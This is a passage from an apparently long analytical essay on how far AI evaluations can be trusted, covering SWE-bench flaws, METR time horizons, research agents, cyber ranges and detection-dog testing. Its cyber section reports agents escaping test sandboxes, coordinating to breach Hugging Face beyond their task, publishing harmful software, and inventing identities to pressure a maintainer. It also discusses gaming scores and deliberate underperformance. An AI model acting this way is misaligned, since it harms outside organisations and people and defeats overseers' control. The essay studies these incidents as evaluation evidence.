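| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
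|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Which problems OpenAI reviewed | Those its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | Those an automated filter flagged as suspect |
| Problems reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The lower figure for SWE-bench Pro comes from AI agents, whose findings a researcher checked. The higher one comes from software engineers, with five reviewing each problem. OpenAI settled on about 30 per cent.

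The often-quoted 59.4 per cent therefore applies to problems that were difficult for a strong model, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. The share for the whole benchmark is at least 16 per cent, and could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

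Unlike unfair tests, contamination raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three reproduced the original patch or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter in training, from the project's release notes.

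The SWE-bench Pro figures suggest that some passes are undeserved there too. A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks fails only 19.7 per cent, so if 27 to 34 per cent are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14 per cent of the benchmark. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the solution. Some tests also check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. Removing the broken tasks from the total would therefore not show whether the published score is too high or too low.

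### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers decide which patches become part of its code, so their decisions are a criterion for judging coding tests. METR, a California research non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) how four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects judged AI-written patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the project's official code.) The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

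The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68 per cent of them, though the projects had accepted them all. Maintainers' decisions, like supervisors' ratings of firefighters, are an unreliable criterion. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

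The correction accounts for good patches that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad patches that they wrongly accept. Suppose maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's passing patches, which the correction raises to 50 per cent. If they also accept 10 per cent of bad patches, then 41 per cent of the passing patches are good. The human patches may also have had an advantage, because a maintainer might recognise a patch already in the project. These errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, so "roughly half" seems a fair summary, but a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

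METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers thought the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because the sample is small and a test can reject correct solutions even when most of the patches that fail it are wrong.

How much the rejections matter depends on the mission. Some patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, which would matter to almost anyone. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to an open-source project that has to maintain the code for years but may not matter to a company that wants an agent to run one experiment. METR points out that the models had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after comments, and that better prompting might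 fix many of the faults. The study is therefore good evidence that passing the tests overstates how often a model's first attempt is usable. It is much weaker evidence that the model couldn't produce usable code with more elicitation, and a dangerous-capability threshold depends on what the model could do with that elicitation.

An earlier randomised trial measured AI's effect on developers' speed rather than the quality of patches. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the maintainers' verdicts make that result slightly less surprising, presumably because a developer has to find and fix whatever the tests would have missed. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the trial, so its result is historical, but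 it still shows that a model can solve a large share of test problems without saving its users time.

### Measuring ability in human time

A pass rate depends on how hard the problems happen to be, so 60 per cent on one benchmark can't be compared with 60 per cent on another. METR's time horizon instead expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method and reanalyse METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models. An estimate takes four steps:

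1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times. The average of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) is the task's human time, *t*. For 29 per cent of the tasks there were no usable timings, so METR used an expert's figure.
2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.
3. A statistician fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, to the model's probability of success, *p*, as tasks get longer: log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*. Here *α* is higher for more able models, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the human time doubles.
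4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. There the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α* / *β*.

Suppose *α* is 4 and *β* is 0.8. Then log₂ *t* is 5 at a 50 per cent chance of success, so the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. This is the time a human needs for the task; the model might take two minutes or two hours. The same curve gives a horizon of about 10 minutes at an 80 per cent chance of success and about 36 seconds at 99 per cent. These shorter horizons are more relevant to somebody who needs a dependable worker. A threshold for dangerous ability may need to use a success rate below 50 per cent, because an attacker may be able to retry.

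GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and horizons have since grown exponentially. The chart has influenced debates on AI policy because of that growth, but whether it measures growth in ability depends on how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for a model.

### Where longer tasks are no harder

Nguyen and Fithian list conditions that must hold for the horizon to be valid. The tasks should be representative of real work. One number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability should be enough to describe the results. Human time should mean the same thing on every task, and METR should measure it well. Nguyen and Fithian assume these conditions hold and test two more, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

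Predictiveness means that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. If a 30-minute task is no harder for a model than a 3-minute one, a small gain in ability can raise the model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Comparability means that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty anywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes this, because it uses the same *β* for every doubling.

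To test these conditions, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat. Moving a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. The flexible curve predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 of their measures.

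This changes the estimates mainly for models of GPT-4's era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same estimates. The overall trend also holds when ability is not converted into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

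Repeated runs of a model at the same task were also far from independent in these data. A model's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. Ten failures at one task are therefore much weaker evidence of inability than one failure at each of ten different tasks.

The conditions that Nguyen and Fithian assume are at least as doubtful as the two they test. A program grades the runs, so the horizon, like the SWE-bench scores, could include successes that no maintainer would accept. The horizon also depends on whether evaluators count runs in which a model cheats. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way for projects that take months, such as most research. Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor predictor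 of whether a model succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are weakly correlated on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of office and other paid work.

### Ability, size and the quirks of a test

If scores on one coding benchmark are doubtful, a raw correlation with scores on another is weak evidence that both measure coding, because nearly all benchmark scores rise with a model's size. If two tests each correlate 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate 0.49 with each other (0.7 × 0.7).

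Kearns tries to separate three influences on an AI model's scores, using a statistical model in which size affects a few hidden abilities, these abilities affect the scores, and each test has its own error, such as from an awkward answer format. He fitted the statistical model to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, with subjects from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict. Something besides size therefore contributes to the correlation, but training data or methods could explain it as well as ability could.

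Unlike a plain correlation, Kearns's model makes predictions that can fail. If the hidden abilities are real, they should predict scores on a test not used to estimate them. Kearns left out one set of questions at a time, fitted the prediction on the weaker AI models' scores, and used it to forecast the strongest models' scores. His model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that does not account for test-specific error and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. It beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, but chance could easily have produced the overall difference.

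In the standard analysis, the dominant factor, which Kearns considers a stand-in for size, accounts for 72 per cent of the variation the tests share. In his model, the two largest factors account for 41 and 36 per cent. However, he reports almost the same split from a version that allows for the S-shaped relation between ability and score but leaves out size. Allowing for the S-shape, rather than including size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three main abilities in his model are also still closely related to size, so the model has not fully separated ability from size.

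The method could still be useful for coding benchmarks. If several of them measured a shared ability that model size and unrelated tests didn't explain, there would be better reason to call it coding ability. But all the evidence would still come from tests, and a set of benchmarks that all give credit for patches no maintainer would accept could easily pass this check.

### Agents given unpublished research questions

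For AI research, the test closest to the mission is to give a model a research question and see what it finds. Some developers have submitted the resulting papers to scientific conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025, but it was one of three submissions, and a developer who submits many papers can report only the successes. Conference decisions are also unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

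Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so no model could have seen the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

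Both rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

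The agents failed at the parts of research that no automatic test scored. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although each had more than half of its computing budget left. One human reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

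A benchmark made of well-defined problems would miss most of this, because its designers have already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. In Messick's terms, coding tests used to judge research ability underrepresent the construct. This error leads people to overestimate the model, so a threshold based on coding scores would tend to give a false alarm about full automation of research.

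Two rejected papers are weak evidence of inability, though. By the calculation used earlier for repeated trials, a unit that fails two independent attempts could still have a true success rate of 78 per cent. The reasons for failure are more informative than the count, because both agents made similar mistakes and the grades weren't close to acceptance. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same faults. Unlike the earlier runs, it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found some realistic data.

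The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different answer to the question the papers addressed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose both facts, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others can judge them. A fairer comparison would give outside experts the agents' papers mixed with human ones. Some of the human papers should come from researchers who also had only six days, to help show how much of the failure was due to the deadline.

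It is also unclear whether the tests elicited the agents' full abilities. The agents did better with more reasoning than in two pilot runs without it, and better agent software might help further. Anthropic's strongest model was not a fair candidate because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. That may be a sensible safeguard, but outsiders who test the restricted model can't find out what the unrestricted one could do inside the company.

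Kirgis and colleagues also concede that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear numerical goal, such as training a small language model faster. An agent that chooses poor research questions could still greatly speed up a laboratory where staff choose the questions and the agent does the engineering. The rejected papers are evidence about whether agents can replace researchers, but they don't show how much faster researchers can work with agents. A developer could measure that directly by randomly assigning its own research projects to be done with or without agents, much as METR did with programmers. People who don't know which projects used agents would then judge the results.

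## Simulated cyber attacks and breaches of real systems

Evaluators can simulate a cyber attack more completely than an earthquake or an epidemic, because a mock company network can run the same software as a real one. In 2026, AI agents also broke into the systems of real organisations while taking such tests. Nobody meant to collect this evidence, but these breaches are about the closest thing to a criterion that dangerous-capability evaluations have had.

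### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the answer instantly, so evaluators can run many challenges with little effort. But each challenge resembles only one stage of an attack, and a real attacker has to link dozens of stages across many machines, often over days or weeks.

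A cyber range comes closer to this. It is a simulated network that a model has to attack in many steps, with later steps building on earlier ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic benchmark, has separate tasks for breaking in through a website and moving through the network afterwards. An agent gets up to 150 steps to break in and 500 to move through the network, with a two-hour limit on either task. Splitting the attack helps show where an agent fails, as separate segments would in a biology trial, but it does not show whether one agent could carry out the whole attack.

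Single puzzles are now too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that no model could complete any expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours.

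### Three completions in ten

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The last column of this table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

| Model | Complete attacks | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
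| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The later version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one, but if the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement. The later version completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

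The tie between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people pointed to GPT-5.5's equal performance on various cyber benchmarks to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' capabilities. The tie on this cyber range adds little to their case, because one model could succeed three times as often in the long run and still tie with the other over ten attempts.

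Counting only complete attacks also magnifies small differences in the success rate at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time would complete 30 per cent of attacks, and one that succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time would complete 60 per cent. The average number of completed steps is less sensitive to these differences. It was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

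The success rate also depends on the computing budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven earlier models on its two ranges and found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, without levelling off. An attacker who could pay for more computing might therefore do better than 3 in 10.

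Some failures also provide little evidence about the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI says its two ranges are easier than real targets because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model starts with network access and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

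The absence of defenders matters especially when attacks are repeated. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 97 per cent of the time. This calculation is fair for a range, where every attempt starts afresh. In a real company, a failed attempt may alert staff who then block the way in, so ten attempts could be little more likely to succeed than one.

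AISI's newest range, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), adds some of what was missing. It simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

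The earlier calculation for repeated trials puts the true success rate at 78 per cent or more after 12 successes in a row. However, all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy but test it against only one hardened network.

Zero Energy still lacks a security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy's computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. It also had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct this in the next version, which will test models from both outside and inside the network.

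Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network, despite its omissions, may be more secure than many real ones.

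The ability to evade detection may be largely separate from the ability to attack. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. On Zero Energy, one of these models succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. A range without defenders can therefore show a huge improvement in attacking while the ability to avoid detection has hardly changed. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, so either its standard for that label was higher than AISI's or its targets were harder in some other way.

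A copy of a working system is a closer substitute for the mission. AISI has had several models look for weaknesses in its staging environment, a trial copy of its own systems with the same detection and defences as the live version. All the models found something worth fixing. Other organisations could do the same, which would test models on a varied sample of networks that a single range can't provide.

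### What a model can do and what it tends to do

On a cyber range, evaluators tell the model to attack, so they measure its ability to do so with suitable instructions and tools. They don't measure its tendency to attack when nobody has asked it to and it could do something else. Similarly, a rescue exercise can show that a team is able to work in an unstable building, but not whether the team would enter one against orders.

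A single success proves an ability, but a tendency is a rate that can change with the task, instructions and safeguards. The breaches of 2026 provide some evidence of both the ability and the tendency.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the company's infrastructure.

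Range results had given some sign of this ability. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests. But the most direct warnings came from OpenAI's own training and tests. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through an internal service, and a month later agents in an ExploitGym run took control of that service. An alert on 27 June led staff to the run, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

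Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. By working together, agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

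The unit that breached Hugging Face was therefore a large group of agents. This helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could take part in a real breach yet fail every attempt at Zero Energy. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents could use what others had discovered. Testing one agent at a time would underestimate a group like this, just as firefighters' individual scores can be a poor guide to what a crew can do.

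The breach is also evidence of how the agents tend to behave, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and some joined the attack while recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They apparently wanted mainly to learn how the test scored them. But the conditions were unusual, because some of the tasks were impossible by mistake and OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

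OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models used basic techniques to break into the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The models' ability to break into systems was unsurprising after AISI's results on The Last Ones, but the incidents confirmed that it extended to poorly protected systems outside a cyber range.

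The breaches of real systems are harder to interpret as evidence of tendency because Anthropic had asked the models to attack a mock target, and for most of each run the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. Their behaviour after signs appeared that the targets were real is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and continued, while a newer research model stopped. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that the targets were real, dismissed it, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

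Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Each model had a different target and different clues.

AISI's *Incident Report* is stronger evidence of what agents tend to do than of what they can do. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with open internet access, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. The most serious attempts all failed. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, so its earlier tests had given little warning.

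### Events without a denominator

An incident can refute a claim that something is impossible. To estimate how often it happens, researchers also need to know how many times it could have happened. The reports contain several possible denominators, and they give very different rates:

| What is counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the message board that joined the attack | about 700 | about 1,200 | 58% |
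| All OpenAI agents in the test that joined the attack | about 700 | at least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |
| Anthropic runs that breached a real organisation | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Mythos 5 runs at AISI with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs at AISI with unsanctioned actions | 1 | 35 | 3% |

METR says OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least 20,000. The lower of the two OpenAI rates is for agents given this test, and the higher is for agents that had already found others planning to cheat. Neither rate accounts for how one agent's decision to attack made it easier for the next to follow.

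Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 is no better as a measure of tendency, because it includes every run in which the model could have reached the internet. In most of those runs, the model presumably had a working mock target and no reason to look elsewhere. A more useful denominator would be the runs in which the intended target was unreachable and a real one was available, of which there might be very few.

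AISI's figures are the most informative, since they come from a known number of attempts at one challenge. The interval for Mythos 5 is still about 10 to 36 per cent. Some agents found and used accounts an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the interval should be wider. Some prompts also wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

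All these rates measure how often agents acted against real targets. The success rate of serious attacks is even less certain, because failures mostly go uncounted. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts but doesn't say how many. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. This doesn't imply a success rate of one in 9,000, because scanning a target is far short of attacking it.

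The agents also did not choose a representative sample of targets. They attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material related to their test, and Anthropic's model searched until it found an easy target. These breaches therefore show little about how secure the average system is.

Researchers also know only about the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. Those breaches might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched its records. A developer that searches thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't.

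Disclosure is selective even after a thorough search. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some editing decisions.

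The volume of records limited the investigation too. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Investigators caught several errors and expect they missed others. The broad facts of the breach don't depend on this analysis, since Hugging Face and OpenAI had separately traced the intrusion, but claims about how many agents did what, and why, deserve more caution.

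Developers could measure some of this by recording, for every test run, whether the agent had a way out of the test environment, whether it tried to use it, and what happened. They could also repeat the conditions of an incident in a sealed copy, randomly varying whether the task is solvable and whether the instructions say which systems are out of bounds. Such an experiment would test Anthropic's view that clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. Outsiders have not been able to run one on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI deactivated it and METR could not query it.

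Even a long series of runs without a failure would leave some doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Realism against containment

AISI had given its agents open internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announces tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October.

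AISI then ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This was a sensible precaution with models that had attacked real people's projects, but it stopped them from looking up faults or downloading tools, things any human attacker would do. The two Astra models solved the range anyway, so the restriction does not weaken that result. But AISI can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures whether the model would also have failed with a real attacker's resources.

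## Tests in which the test-taker does or does not know it is being tested

A test predicts performance on a mission only if the unit behaves in the test as it would on the mission. A unit that knows it is being tested may behave differently. It can try harder than usual or rehearse, as some rescue teams did before their classification exercises. It can also exploit the scoring to earn marks without doing the task. Rehearsal and exploitation make a pass less trustworthy. A unit can also deliberately score below its ability, which makes a failure less trustworthy.

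Testers can hide the right answer from the test-taker, which makes the test blind, or hide the test itself, which makes it covert. Dog handlers and airport screeners have taken both kinds of test for years. Both are harder to arrange for AI models, because a model may detect from the task alone that it is being tested.

### Dogs that find what their handlers expect

A detection dog signals a find, for example by sitting or barking, and its handler then reports an alert. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, examined whether the handler's expectations affect the result. Eighteen certified teams each searched four rooms twice in a church they did not know. UC Davis Health (2011) reports that the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that red paper would mark the spot in two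 of the rooms. But no room contained a target scent. Two rooms contained hidden sausages and tennis balls to tempt the dogs, and one of these also had the red paper.

All 225 alerts that the handlers reported in 144 searches were therefore wrong. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, note that teams alerted in 85 per cent of the searches and that only one team never alerted. In the marked rooms, alerts were more common at the paper than elsewhere. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, also drew more alerts than the food and toys.

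The study is better evidence about where false alerts happen than about how many the handlers' beliefs cause. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four conditions, although searches without any alert were more common in the unmarked rooms. Handlers also had reason to expect targets in every room, so the study had no comparison group that expected to find nothing.

Ensminger and Papet also object that some scent may have remained in the rooms, because an experimenter had briefly put containers of marijuana and gunpowder in each one to keep up the deception. This is a fair criticism of the total number of alerts, but leftover scent can't easily explain why the alerts clustered around pieces of paper. Their other objection is that the researchers made no video, so nobody can tell whether the dogs responded to their handlers' unconscious signals or the handlers reported alerts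 that the dogs hadn't given. A trainer would need to know which happened, but both are false alerts to someone deciding whether to trust the team.

A later experiment, in which handlers differed less in what they knew, found a smaller effect. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had 20 professional and 39 amateur teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the others nothing about numbers. Amateurs who weren't told searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, but false alerts there were about as common in both groups. With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Even if the true false-alert rates among amateurs had been 35 and 65 per cent, it would have had only about an even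 chance of detecting the difference. The two groups also said they had similar expectations of finding something in the last area, so the instructions may not have changed what handlers believed.

Overall, 40 per cent of the professionals and 51 per cent of the amateurs gave a false alert in the empty area. Two of the eight amateurs who had already found both targets, and knew there were no more, still reported a third.

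### What a blind test removes

In a single-blind test the handler doesn't know where the target is, but the official does. In a double-blind test nobody present knows, so nobody can give the answer away by slowing down or staring at the right suitcase. Guidelines from SWGDOG, an American working group on detector dogs, describe both kinds and require the single-blind assessment to include a search with no target.

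Searches with no target to find matter as much as blinding. If every room in a test contains a target, a team that alerts in every room never misses one. Ensminger and Papet quote an Arizona court on a dog that alerted on nearly every vehicle it sniffed. The court found it hard to see why a dog was necessary if virtually all the vehicles carried drugs or their scent.

NPR describes a stricter certification by the Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, rolls dice to decide which cars or suitcases will hold drugs, and neither the handler being tested nor the test administrator knows the result. Sometimes the dice produce several empty searches in a row. At one event, some new teams failed such a sequence, and Helfers thinks their handlers couldn't stop expecting drugs to be there.

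Even in a blind test, targets are usually much more common than in real work. Suppose a team finds 90 per cent of targets and gives a false alert in 10 per cent of empty searches. If half the searches in a test have a target, 90 per cent of the team's alerts will be correct. If only one in a hundred real searches has a target, about 8 per cent of its alerts will be correct. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed explosives-dog handlers. The handlers described differences between test formats and field work, and asked for practice with few targets and more distractions.

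Blinding also can't make up for a narrow sample. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* (Rojas-Guevara, Prada-Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind certification of Colombian police dogs that search for trafficked wildlife. The dogs' sensitivity (the share of targets found) and specificity (the share of non-targets ignored) were between 0.95 and 1.00. But these were the best four of 22 dogs, tested over three days in controlled conditions. This is good evidence that those four can tell the scents apart, but much weaker evidence of how well the programme would train an ordinary dog.

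Whether double-blind testing is worth the extra trouble is still unsettled. DeChant and colleagues found similar accuracy in single-blind and double-blind searches by 53 of their teams. However, in the "double-blind" searches the judge still knew where the target was but faced a wall. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional signals, and a colleague who hopes the team will pass might give away more. When a commenter on a draft American standard proposed making 60 to 75 per cent of the test double-blind, the AAFS Standards Board replied that this was "not logistically feasible".

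### Covert tests at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 450 airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), GAO testimony to the Senate, describes the proficiency review that TSA screeners take each year. They identify prohibited items on an X-ray machine and demonstrate skills such as pat-downs. Those who fail a part two or three times can lose their jobs, so screeners at checkpoints have generally passed.

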